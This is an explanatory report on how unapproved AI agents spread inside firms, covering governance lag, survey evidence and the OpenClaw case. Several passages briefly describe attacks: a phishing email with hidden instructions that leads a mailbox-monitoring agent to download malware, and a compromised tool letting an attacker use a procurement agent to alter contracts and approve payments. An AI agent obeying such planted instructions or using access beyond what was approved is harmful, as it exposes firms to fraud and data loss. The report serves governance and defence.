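# How quickly unapproved AI agents spread inside firms ahead of governance

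## What is an unapproved AI agent, and what does it mean for governance to lag?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. An unapproved (or unsanctioned) agent is one used for a firm's work without the approval the firm's rules require. Employees can often set one up without the IT department's help, so it can be working with the firm's email and files well before anyone responsible for the firm's risks hears about it. Governance lag is the time between the agent's first use and that discovery.

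Suppose an analyst at an insurance company spends every Monday morning copying claims figures from emails into a spreadsheet. She installs a desktop agent on her work laptop and pays for the subscription herself. She connects it to her work email and the team's online drive, lets it read the laptop's documents folder, types a description of the Monday job, and schedules it for seven each week. The spreadsheet is ready when she arrives. She shows the agent to the colleague at the next desk, who asks for the link.

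Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells an agent that can do this kind of work to individuals as well as companies. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the agent reads and writes files on the user's computer, works in connected apps, clicks and fills in forms in a browser, and keeps working after the user closes the laptop. Scheduled tasks run on Anthropic's servers and, as its instructions for them explain, can use any connector (a link to an outside service such as Slack) that the user has already set up. The firm's settings may still limit the agent, since some mail systems block outside apps until an administrator approves them and some company laptops block new software.

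### Agents, chatbots and MCP servers

A chatbot gives an answer and leaves the person to decide what to do with it. In an agent, a program carries out the model's output as an instruction, such as searching the mailbox for "claims total", and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next instruction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a paper on finding agents on company laptops, count software as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a browser or the file system. A commercial product can meet this definition, and so can a home-made script of a few dozen lines.

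The official definition is close to theirs. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom stress that agents pursue "underspecified objectives" and are designed to run without continuous human intervention. The analyst, for example, described a spreadsheet but never listed which emails to open.

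Products that firms already have can also change from chatbots into agents. Anthropic is merging its chat and Cowork modes so that any conversation can take on an agent's task. The merged version is rolling out to individual subscribers, while Enterprise customers get it only if they turn it on. A firm that approved a chatbot last year may need to check whether that approval covers agent tasks.

Many agents reach tools and data sources through MCP servers, which are small programs that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic published in November 2024. Installing one takes little skill. The protocol's documentation tells the user to open a settings file, paste in a few lines that name the server and the folders it may touch, and restart the application. It warns that the server "runs with your user account permissions" and so can do anything to files that the user could do by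 hand. Only the server program enforces the folder list, and the operating system restricts the server no more than it restricts the user.

### What changes when the software acts

Until recently, the main worry about AI at work was that employees would paste confidential information into public chatbots. Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to one. Much of the evidence on unapproved AI still concerns this kind of use. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 said informal use of public AI tools was common. Nearly all of this use was people typing into a tool and reading the reply, and the researchers found no evidence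 of agents. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because senior staff may not know what happens on every laptop.

When somebody pastes a passage into a chatbot, the firm loses control of that passage, which the person chose and sent once. The analyst's agent can reach more because it acts with her permissions. If she can open ten years of claims correspondence, a connector to her mailbox may open it too. The agent also reads what other people send her. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe attackers who hide instructions in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the mailbox downloads malware, whereas with a chatbot such an email has to fool a person first.

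Cowork has real safeguards against this. It can access only the local folders its user has connected, and it needs explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file. In "Manual" mode, the user approves most actions one by one. But the user can also pick "Auto", where an automated check replaces most approval requests, or "Skip", where the agent acts with almost no checks. Anthropic runs the agent's code in an isolated environment, but acknowledges that isolation "doesn't change what Claude can read or do" through access the user has granted.

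An agent also keeps running, so the Monday job goes ahead while the analyst is on holiday and can go wrong with nobody watching. The mail system's log may show little more than her account reading her mail.

An unapproved agent also leaves behind other unapproved software. Canale and Soulis list scripts, automations, software packages and MCP servers, some of which call a language model themselves. They argue that unapproved software could grow exponentially if these leftovers produce new ones faster than the firm retires the old. They concede that they know of no measurement of that rate, so for now this is only a plausible mechanism. The agent leaves data behind too. If the analyst resigns, the firm can close her email account, but the agent's saved sessions, which contain claims data, stay in her own Claude account.

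### Four cases that surveys blur

Firms have faced versions of this problem before. Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that employees use for work without formal approval from the IT department. Bring your own device (BYOD) is the use of personal phones, tablets and laptops for work. Many firms permit it, but where they do not, it is a form of shadow IT. Shadow AI is shadow IT consisting of AI tools, from chatbots to agents.

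*Shadow IT*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines shadow IT slightly differently, as the "unknown assets" in use for business purposes. The two definitions differ when a manager knows about a tool that nobody approved, or when the firm approved a tool and then lost track of it. For governance lag, whether a tool is unknown matters at least as much as whether it is unapproved.

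The phrase "unapproved agent" covers four situations, and they call for different responses.

A *banned tool* is one the firm has named and forbidden, as Samsung did. Employees who know of the ban and keep using the tool have a reason to hide their use, so staff surveys will probably undercount it.

The analyst is probably using a tool that no rule mentions. Canale and Soulis assume that the typical user means well and often does not know a policy exists. The agent is strictly unapproved if the firm requires approval for any new software. If the firm only has a list of prohibited products, the agent is allowed by default, even though nobody has looked at the risk. Rules often don't mention home-made agents, since a script has no product name to list.

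An employee may use a permitted tool through a personal account. Suppose the insurer pays for a company plan, but the analyst signs in with her own subscription, perhaps because she already had it. The software is the same, but the controls differ. On Cowork's company plans, an administrator decides whether Auto mode is available, and the company can require fresh approval in each task for connector tools that can write data. An owner of the company's account must also add any custom connector before other members can link their own accounts to it. On a personal plan, the analyst makes all these choices herself. A scan of installed programs would still show an approved product.

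*An approved agent can have wider access than anyone approved.* ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a procurement agent. The firm grants it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and evaluates the permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow then gains all of the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The agencies call the growth of such permissions scope creep. It can happen without a decision by anyone at the firm, because a supplier can add AI features to software already in use. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found this happening among the infrastructure operators they studied. A search for unlisted agents will miss the procurement agent because it is already on the list.

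Survey questions rarely distinguish between these. Canale and Soulis cite one study that counted people "bringing their own AI tools to work" and another that counted employees who admitted using AI against their organisation's policies. The first count includes people whose employers had no objection, while the second misses people using tools that no rule mentions, and probably most employees who didn't know there was a rule. Neither would include the procurement agent. Some figures also come from people reporting on others. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* reports that 29% of employees use unsanctioned agents, based on a survey of data security professionals.

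Microsoft sells tools for managing agents, but the questions it lists for firms are still good ones: how many agents are running, who owns each, what data they touch, and which of them the firm has sanctioned. A firm that can answer these has an inventory, a list of the agents it runs with an owner and permissions for each. To cover all four cases, the list must also include the account each agent runs under and the access the firm originally approved.

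### How news of a risk should reach the board

On paper, a large firm has a set route for reporting the analyst's agent. She tells her manager, who asks IT or the security team to find out what the agent can reach. If the problem is serious or keeps turning up in other departments, IT or security passes it to the risk function, which combines reports from across the firm and takes the large ones to senior executives. Internal audit separately checks whether this process works. A board committee, usually the audit or risk committee, hears from all of them and informs the full board.

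The standard description of these roles is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). People who do the firm's ordinary work, including the analyst and her manager, hold first-line roles and remain responsible for the risks they take. Second-line roles, such as compliance, information security and risk management, support and challenge the first line. Internal audit, the third line, answers to the board, and its head can meet the board without management present. The IIA revised the model in July 2026, but Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a company that sells risk software, found no material difference from the 2020 version.

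All the roles operate at the same time, and the IIA warns against reading the numbers as a sequence. Internal audit might find the agent before the analyst's manager does. A reporting line is the person or body that an employee or function answers to and reports problems to. A chief risk officer may have a direct reporting line to the board, and the law requires this in some regulated financial firms. An independent risk function is a group of staff who check risks but do not answer to the managers responsible for those risks. According to the IIA, the second line can have some of this independence but never all of it, because its work is part of management.

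In the United States, law reinforces the last step of this route, from managers to the board. A rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, calls for listed companies to describe how the managers responsible for cyber risk learn of incidents and whether those managers report to the board or one of its committees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*, a survey of annual reports from S&P 100 companies, found that most assign cybersecurity to a board committee and explain how information reaches it.

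No such rule covers the first stretch, from the analyst to her manager, and every later stage depends on her speaking up or on somebody finding the agent without her. She may see nothing to report, or she may have watched a colleague get into trouble. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes New Guidance on Shadow IT* quotes the NCSC's advice that if a firm punishes staff for unapproved tools, "their peers will be reluctant to tell you" about their own.

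### Three clocks

"Governance lag" can mean three different delays, all of which start at first use. That can be the first use of one particular agent or of any agent in the firm, and the difference matters. For scope creep, the delay starts on the day the agent's access first exceeded what the firm approved.

*Time to discovery* ends when someone whose job covers the firm's risks, in IT, security, compliance or the risk function, learns that the agent exists. It does not end when a colleague finds out, or when a manager finds out and lets the agent run.

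*Time to a working control* ends when the firm can limit or stop what the agent does. The word "working" is needed because the IIA's definition of a control covers any action to manage risk, so a memo reminding staff of the rules would qualify. For the analyst, a working control might be a company account with read-only access to one mail folder. Deleting the app from her laptop would not be enough, because the scheduled task runs on Anthropic's servers and would still have access to her mailbox.

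*Time to board knowledge* ends when the board or the responsible committee receives a report that unapproved agents are in use in the firm. A general briefing on AI does not count.

An example with invented dates shows how far apart the three measures can be. The analyst's agent first runs on 2 March. A security engineer notices an unfamiliar app with access to the analyst's mailbox on 20 April, 49 days later. By 1 June, 91 days after the first run, the firm has cut the connection and moved the job to a company account. The audit committee reads about it in a quarterly report on 17 September, 199 days after the first run. The lag at this firm is therefore seven weeks if measured to detection, but more than six months if measured to the committee's report.

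Discovery, control and board awareness need not happen in that order. A board may hear of an agent because it has caused an incident, while the security team is still working out how to switch it off. A firm can even stop an agent it doesn't know about by blocking all outside apps from its mail system.

The spread of unapproved agents and the lag in governance are harder to measure than to define. A survey that counts users on one date does not measure delay. Records of discovered agents do, but they leave out agents the firm has not yet found, so the average delay they show will usually be too short. Detection tools also miss agents. Canale and Soulis tested a detector that scans Windows laptops every hour, and on their single test machine about one scan in three caught an agent that ran intermittently. The detector does not cover agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud.

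## How many workers and firms use agents without approval?

No one has yet counted unapproved agents in a representative sample of workers or firms. Almost all the figures on agents come from companies that sell software for finding or controlling them. There are good surveys of AI use in general, a few of which also asked who supplied the tool, and they are useful partly as a check on the vendors' figures.

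### Three figures for AI use in general

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025 that seem to contradict each other. The Census Bureau's business survey, which gets about 20,000 replies per round, found that about 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey of working-age adults found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's survey of senior executives implied that about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

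All three figures can be right because they measure different things. For example, an economy might have ten firms, nine with 10 employees each and one with 410. If the big firm and one small firm use AI, and half the people at those two firms use it, then 20% of firms use AI, 42% of workers use it, and 84% of workers are at a firm that uses it. Similarly, in the United States, firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of all firms but have 56% of the jobs, and they are also the heaviest adopters of AI.

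Firm size explains only part of the difference. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that the Census figure rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, which is still less than half of 78%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who answers and what they think counts as use. Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use, while people answering the Census Bureau may think it is asking only about substantial use.

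The wording of a question can greatly change a survey's result. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", the measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

The share of firms using AI has changed little since then, staying between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share of workers using generative AI for work reached 45% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Many workers use AI only occasionally. Gallup polled 23,717 employed Americans early in 2026 and found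 that 50% used AI at work at least a few times a year and 13% used it daily, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026).

### The gap between firms and workers

Before the Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI use in production, the survey put AI use at 5% to 7% of firms, while surveys of workers found 35% to 40% using it. One explanation was that employees were using AI without telling their employers, but economists writing for the St. Louis Fed argue that the gap was "mostly illusory". In Europe, where surveys ask about both, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. From this pattern, they estimate that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025, though the new Census question found only half that share. They attribute the shortfall to design differences, such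 as the Census Bureau asking one general question where the European survey lists eight specific technologies.

Allen similarly thinks hidden use is unlikely to be a major cause of the differences between surveys, though for a different reason. Early workplace surveys found a fair amount of AI use that IT or management had not approved or did not know about, but executives now report very high adoption.

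This is a good objection to using the gap as a measure of shadow AI, but we can learn much less from it about how common shadow AI is. Allen allows that shadow AI may still be "a substantive problem for organizations". Most unapproved use would create no gap between the worker and firm surveys. The insurance analyst with her own desktop agent counts as a worker who uses AI, and if her employer has a company plan for some other tool, it counts as a firm that uses AI. The two surveys then agree even though her agent is unapproved.

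The Census data also contain some evidence that firms miss part of what their staff do, though the data cover only use that firms knew about, since a representative of each firm gave the answers. Bonney and colleagues report that workers use AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms use it in a business function. At least 5% of firms must therefore have workers who use AI but no business function that does.

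The 23% of firms whose representatives report any use of AI in employees' work account for about 41% of jobs. But around 41% of workers say they use it themselves, which would require almost everyone at those firms to be a user. The two surveys cover somewhat different populations, since the worker survey can include government employees. Even so, many representatives probably either did not know about their colleagues' use or thought it too minor to report. About one in ten respondents to the main Census question on AI said they did not know.

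### Who supplied the tool

For *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) interviewed a representative sample of about 9,800 German employees, independently of their employers, in the second half of 2024. Of these employees, 64% used AI tools at work at least occasionally, while surveys of German firms typically find 10% to 27% using AI. Only about a third of the users said their employer had introduced their main AI tool, which implies that roughly 43% of all German employees relied mainly on a tool they had found themselves. Because the interviews asked workers where they got their tools, this estimate doesn't depend on comparing worker and firm surveys.

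The researchers call this use informal, a broader category than forbidden use. It includes a clerk who occasionally runs a letter through a free translation site, whether or not the employer would mind. The interviews also predate most workplace agents.

The pattern is similar in the United States. In March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 2,021 adults for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses at random. It asked the 373 people who had used an AI service for work in the past week whether their employer paid for it or provided it. Half had used only a personal subscription or no subscription, 33% had used an employer's service, and 11% had used both, so 61% did at least some work with a tool of their own. With 373 respondents, each share has a margin of error of about five points.

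Ipsos (2026) polled 1,103 employed adults in July, and 469 of them had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days. This time Epoch AI asked about each service separately and recorded the type of subscription each person used most, separating free plans from paid personal ones. By October it had gone back to one overall question, and in *Polling on AI usage* (2026) it warns that changes of wording may affect the answers, so the three polls don't show a trend. If 43% of employed adults use AI for work in a given week and 61% of those use a tool of their own, then roughly a quarter of employed Americans use their own AI tool for work each week.

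Using a personal account doesn't prove that the use is unapproved. Freelancers pay for their own tools and have no employer to ask for approval. Some employers let staff use any tool as long as no client data goes in, and others have no rule. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees for the CV-writing site Resume Now, 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. Conversely, an employee on a company account can switch on an agent feature that nobody approved, and would still be counted in the employer-provided group under the Ipsos question.

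Surveys that asked workers directly about approval give high but varied figures. Okta, which sells login and access software, had the research firm Apprize360 survey 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March 2026. According to Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% had at some point used an AI tool that their IT or security staff had not explicitly approved, and 24% did so regularly. The figure was 59% in a survey of 1,003 employed Americans by the news site Cybernews, as summarised by MarketingProfs. PagerDuty, which sells IT incident software, got a figure of 66% for tools "not allowed" at work, according to Lee at DigitalToday.

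All three companies benefit from striking results, and their questions differ. The Okta question counts people who never needed approval. Everyone in its worker sample had used AI in the previous three months, so the 52% is a share of AI users, not of all employees. Its results vary widely by country (67% in the United States, 31% in France), but the samples in the smaller countries had only about 50 workers each.

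In the Cybernews survey, 57% of respondents said their direct manager knew about their unapproved tools and supported their use. Much of this use is therefore not secret, though a manager knowing about it does not count as discovery by the firm.

### How many people use agents at all

The March Ipsos poll is also the best check on claims about agents. Of the 1,032 people who had used an AI service in the past week, 9% had ever used "an AI system that autonomously completed tasks". That 9% represents about 5% of American adults. Even if all of them had jobs, they would be about 7% of employed people. The share using an unapproved agent for work should be lower, since some of the 9% used one only at home and others had permission.

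This figure could be too low because people may not recognise an agent built into a product they already use, and because adoption may have grown since March 2026.

Vendors' figures are many times higher. Okta found 68% of its knowledge workers using AI agents, but its question gave Microsoft Copilot as an example of an agent. Most people who use Copilot ask it to draft or summarise something, so much of that 68% is chatbot use. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a study for the data-governance company AvePoint, puts the share of employees relying on agents daily or weekly at 46.9%. Its respondents were 750 leaders responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes, who were describing other people's habits and may know them only roughly.

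The same problem affects the most widely repeated figure on unapproved agents, Microsoft's estimate that 29% of employees have used them. It comes from a survey that the research agency Hypothesis Group ran for Microsoft between 16 July and 11 August 2025. The respondents were 1,725 data security leaders in ten countries, all chief information security officers (CISOs) or people with similar authority at organisations with at least 500 employees.

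Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026) contains the full results, but includes neither the 29% nor the question behind it. The figure might be the average of the leaders' guesses about their staff, or the share of leaders who said it happened at their firm. The closest result is that 38% of the leaders were concerned about employees using agents without proper approval or human oversight. The report gives other percentages "of employees", such as 58% using personal credentials for generative AI at work, but those also come from the security leaders.

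Microsoft dropped the caveat in the heading of its press release, "Nearly one in three employees use unapproved AI agents at work". DigitalToday's *Microsoft report warns of double-agent risks as AI agents spread* then reported that 29% of employees "said they had experience" with unapproved agents, but no employees had been asked. The figure is best treated as the impression of security chiefs at larger firms in mid-2025. It is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos result, although the two polls cover different countries and kinds of employer.

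### What managers think they can see

Surveys of managers are a reasonable way to learn what managers believe, but a poor way to count employees' agents. Several 2026 surveys asked leaders how well they could see the AI in their firms and included another question to test their answer.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports a survey that 418 IT and security professionals answered online in January, according to the news site The Paypers. The alliance is an industry non-profit, and Token Security, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey. WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey of 100 C-suite executives and 200 vice presidents in the United States, conducted in May and June. WitnessAI sells software that monitors employees' AI use. The table compares their results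 with those of the Okta and AvePoint surveys. Okta's confidence figure comes from 292 executives whom Apprize360 recruited alongside the workers.

| Survey | What leaders claimed | What the same survey also found |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 68% had high visibility into agents and autonomous workflows | 82% had discovered at least one in the past year that IT or security did not know about |
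| WitnessAI | 68% of C-suite executives and 46% of vice presidents had full confidence in their visibility into AI tools and agents | Among firms using or piloting agents, 18% had all of them inventoried and approved by security |
| Osterman Research | More than 80% were confident they could prevent unauthorised AI-related data access | Up to 72% of the confident firms had an unauthorised-access incident within 12 months |
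| Okta | 90% of executives were confident in their visibility into AI tools | 52% of workers had used an AI tool without explicit approval |

The Cloud Security Alliance result is the most telling because the same people answered both questions. It found that 68% of respondents claimed high visibility and 82% had found an unknown agent, so at least half must have done both. Finding an agent is partly a sign of good detection, since a firm that never looks won't find one. The alliance fairly notes that a team can know enough to keep systems running from day to day without being able to assure anyone that its list of agents is complete.

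The survey's 82% figure needs some care. The question covered any agent "or workflow", and respondents most often found previously unknown ones in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), so some may have been ordinary scripts that used no language model. Someone outside IT may also have approved an agent that IT did not know about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the respondents were reporting agents they had already found.

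WitnessAI's 18% includes only executives who said their firm had inventoried all its agents, so a firm that has inventoried 199 of its 200 agents is grouped with firms that have no inventory. Some of the 18% may also be wrong, because executives can only answer for the agents they know about. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, for the identity-software company Strata Identity, asked whether organisations kept records of their agents, not whether those records were complete. It found that 21% kept a real-time registry and 32% kept records that were not real-time, so around half had some kind of list.

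Okta's comparison of executives and workers is weaker than it looks. The two groups were recruited separately, so the survey cannot show that any executive was wrong about their own firm. An executive can also know about unapproved tools and tolerate them.

Osterman Research found that 6.3% of organisations could not determine whether employees were using unapproved AI tools in 2025, rising to 17.6% in 2026. For unapproved agents, the figure was 21.1%. AvePoint presents the rise as a loss of visibility, but it could equally mean that more leaders now admit they don't know. The share who really don't know about unapproved agents could be well above 21.1%, because some leaders may answer "no" only because nobody has mentioned using them.

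Confidence also seems to fall as people get closer to the work. The 22-point difference between C-suite executives and vice presidents in the WitnessAI survey is too large to be chance with samples of 100 and 200, though the two groups may work at different kinds of firm. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of CISOs felt confident that they could identify all their agents, whereas 90% of executives in another Okta survey were confident in their visibility. The CISOs were asked a harder question, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, a board that asks only the chief executive is likely to get a more reassuring answer than others in the firm would give.

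Firms can't assume that their technical specialists follow the rules. When WitnessAI asked executives where unsanctioned AI use was most common, 47% named IT and infrastructure, ahead of sales at 34%. IT staff may break the rules most, or executives with technology jobs may be more likely to notice when IT staff do.

### How far the numbers go

The better surveys, which cover AI tools of every kind, roughly agree that between half and two-thirds of people who use AI for work have used a tool their employer did not provide or explicitly approve. Okta's figure is the lowest at 52%, the German survey's is the highest, and Ipsos's is in between. The share who broke a rule must be smaller, but none of these surveys measures it separately.

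The evidence supports only a rough estimate for agents. In spring 2026, a few per cent of American employees were probably using an agent for work without approval, and a share above about 7% would be hard to reconcile with the Ipsos poll. The share may well be higher now. A large firm is much more likely than an individual employee to have an unapproved agent. If one employee in 300 had one, distributed at random, about four in five firms with 500 employees would have at least one. The Cloud Security Alliance's 82% is therefore quite believable for the larger firms that already use agents, even though very few employees are involved. It would be far too high for American firms in general, most of which are small and report no AI use.

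Nobody knows what share of the agents working inside firms are unapproved. Calculating it would require a count that includes the agents firms haven't found, and the approval rule that applied to each one. Surveying only workers or only managers isn't enough, because many workers don't know the rules and managers can't count agents they don't know about. A study could get much closer by interviewing employees without their employer's involvement, asking what their software does instead of whether it is an "agent", and then getting the approval rules from the employer. Arntz and colleagues have already done the first part of this for AI tools in general, and they can link their interviews to data on each workplace, but they did not ask about agents or approval rules.

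## How fast does unapproved agent use spread, and does it level off?

To measure how fast unapproved agents spread, we need a tool with a known starting date and several later counts of its use. The best example so far is OpenClaw, a free AI agent that became famous in January 2026.

### OpenClaw's first four months

The programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, a free, open-source AI agent. A user installs it on a computer, links it to a language model such as Claude, and sends it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack. It can answer email, open files, run commands and control a browser, and it keeps running between requests. Most people install it with a one-line command, according to *Technical Advisory*, a report by Bitdefender, which sells security software.

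Steinberger saved the first version of the code on 25 November 2025 (Willison, 2026). By early January he was calling the project Clawdbot. It went viral over the weekend of 24–25 January, according to *The SaaS Attack Surface Just Expanded to Clawdbot*, a post by Nakash (2026) for the security company Reco. On 27 January Steinberger renamed it Moltbot because Anthropic had raised trademark concerns, and three days later he settled on OpenClaw.

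The first counts came within days. On 29 January, Tarre (2026) reported in *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks* that Token Security had found employees using the agent at 22% of its customer organisations. Token Security also commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's survey on unknown agents. In the company's own account, *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, Balilti (2026) adds that the analysis took less than a week.

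Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines, counted copies of the OpenClaw agent that outsiders could reach. Its *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier, which means the number doubled at least every day and a half or so on average.

Neither count shows that the agent was running on firms' own machines, but Bitdefender has some direct evidence that it was. Its software for business networks detected "hundreds" of agents that employees had put on corporate computers. Bitdefender's advisory is undated, but it lists the project at 160,000 GitHub stars, which places the advisory in the first half of February. Bitdefender did not publish the number of computers it monitors, so we can't turn "hundreds" into a rate.

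Financial News (2026) reported that by 8 February three large Korean internet companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, had told staff not to use OpenClaw at work. Asia Business Daily noted that Korean IT companies had not restricted an AI service so broadly since the Chinese model DeepSeek the year before. On 19 February Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warned that such agents were "showing up fast in enterprise pilots" with few built-in security controls. Firms often approve pilots, so this warning covers approved use as well.

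Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks* reported that China's industry ministry first urged organisations to check their exposure but did not ban OpenClaw. On 11 March the authorities barred state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing it on office devices. They also told bank employees to declare any copies they already had, according to CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*.

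### How long the three delays were

A Token Security customer could have learned by 29 January that an employee was using OpenClaw. That would have been about five days after installation if the employee installed it during the viral weekend, or up to 65 days if the employee was among the first users in November. Token Security did not publish when employees started using it, but most had probably started recently, since Censys could see only about 1,000 copies before the surge.

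Most firms do not own software that looks for agents, but by 3 February their IT staff could use free scripts that search a computer for the files OpenClaw leaves behind. Ullrich (2026), dean of research at the security training institute SANS, pointed readers to these scripts in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*. He doubted that a firm could easily spot the agent from network traffic alone, because its copies do not connect to a central server. He dated the OpenClaw framework to the week before, though its first version was then ten weeks old.

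The scripts also have to run on the same computer as the agent. Balilti's main example is an employee who runs the agent on a personal laptop, connects it to the company's Slack, and asks it over WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. A search of company laptops would miss this agent. The firm might find it by reviewing which outside apps have permission to use its Slack workspace.

The Korean companies took at least about two weeks after the viral weekend to put a working control in place. Kakao's notice restricted OpenClaw on its network and on work devices. A notice alone doesn't technically prevent use, but Financial News reported that Naver and Danggeun were also blocking access. Blocking it on every company device still would not stop Balilti's employee, whose agent runs at home.

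Security companies moved at a similar speed. Freestone (2026), in *OpenClaw, the Fastest-Adopted Software Ever, Is Also a Security Blind Spot*, lists warnings from CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Cisco, Sophos and Trend Micro within weeks of the surge. CrowdStrike also released a package for finding and removing the agent across a firm. Freestone argues that banning the agent leaves it in use but out of the firm's view, because employees move it to their personal laptops. He is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data controls as an alternative, but he is right that a ban on company devices doesn't stop use on personal ones.

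None of these accounts gives the date when a board learned that OpenClaw was in use at its own firm, so how long this took is unknown. Directors may have read about OpenClaw in the press within days, but they couldn't have learned from a news story whether their own staff used it. An audit committee that met in mid-January and then once a quarter would have had its next regular meeting in mid-April, about eleven weeks after the surge.

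These delays are probably shorter than usual, because OpenClaw was in the news every day, had a name to search for and left recognisable files on the disk. None of that is true of a home-made script like the insurance analyst's Monday spreadsheet job.

### What the 22% counts

Token Security's 22% is the share of its customers where at least one employee was using the agent. As with the Cloud Security Alliance's 82%, a high share of firms can come from very few people. If each customer had 500 employees and users were spread at random, one user per 2,000 employees would produce the 22%. Users probably cluster in technical teams, so the true share of employees would be somewhat higher, but still far below 22%.

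Token Security did not publish how many customers it examined or how large they were. Firms that buy software for managing agents are probably more interested in agents than most firms, and the customers Token Security names include software companies such as HiBob and Klaviyo. Balilti wrote only that the use was "potentially" outside the security teams' view, so some of it may have been approved. But a search during the first week would have missed everyone who started later, and probably some people using their own laptops.

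The figure changed as other writers repeated it. Samer wrote in *Shadow AI Has Gone Agentic* that 22% of monitored corporate endpoints (laptops and other devices) were running OpenClaw without approval. That would be 220 machines at a firm with 1,000 laptops, whereas one user is enough for a firm to count towards Token Security's figure. The headline of The Biggish's *OpenClaw's security flaws expose enterprise risk* gave 22% as the share of deployments that were unauthorised, which would mean that firms had approved the other 78%. The finding is correct in the text below the headline.

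The same article adds that over half of the firms had granted the agent privileged access. That figure isn't in Balilti's post and may come from another vendor, Noma Security. *ClawdBot's Rapid Rise*, a post by nhi-mgmt-group on a forum for identity-security staff, repeats Noma's claim that 53% of enterprises had given the agent "unauthorized access". Without the original definition, we can't tell whether that means 53% of all Noma's customers or 53% of those where somebody used the agent.

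Business of Tech (2026) correctly reported that Token Security found the agent at 22% of its customers, but concluded that readers "almost certainly" had exposure they hadn't found. This doesn't follow for a single firm, since Token Security found nothing at the other 78%. However, the readers are IT service providers, who look after many firms. If a provider had ten clients, each with an independent 22% chance of having the agent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one had it. Such clients are often small businesses, so their chances were probably lower than 22%.

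Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal, told VentureBeat that employees were installing OpenClaw without permission "across almost every organization", but he gave no number to support this. He may have been describing the firms he talks to, which are likely to have security concerns.

### Did OpenClaw level off?

OpenClaw's fastest growth ended within weeks. It gained 54,000 GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks, in a single weekend, according to nhi-mgmt-group. The total passed 145,000 by early February, when the project also recorded 2 million visitors in one week, according to Fortune (2026). Willison put the total at 196,000 on 15 February, and it reached 247,000 on 2 March. That is about 3,400 new stars a day in the second half of February, far below the pace of the first weekend. Stars measure interest, and people rarely remove them, so the total would keep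 rising even if everyone stopped using the program.

Counts of exposed copies are a closer measure of use, but they are hard to compare. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February for the security-ratings company Bitsight. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported that SecurityScorecard, a competitor, counted over 135,000 on 12 February, and that earlier counts published the same day were much lower. The scanners were therefore still finding copies that already existed, and some of the apparent growth came from better counting.

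CyberDesserts, a security blog, then found 63,070 live copies in Censys's data on 31 March. It considers the SecurityScorecard and Censys methods comparable and concludes that exposure fell by 53%. But Censys's own counts nearly tripled, from 21,639 at the end of January to 63,070 at the end of March. Those two searches also differed, because the January one looked for web pages titled with the agent's two older names. The number probably rose steeply, peaked in February or March, and then declined, but nobody ran the same search often enough to confirm this.

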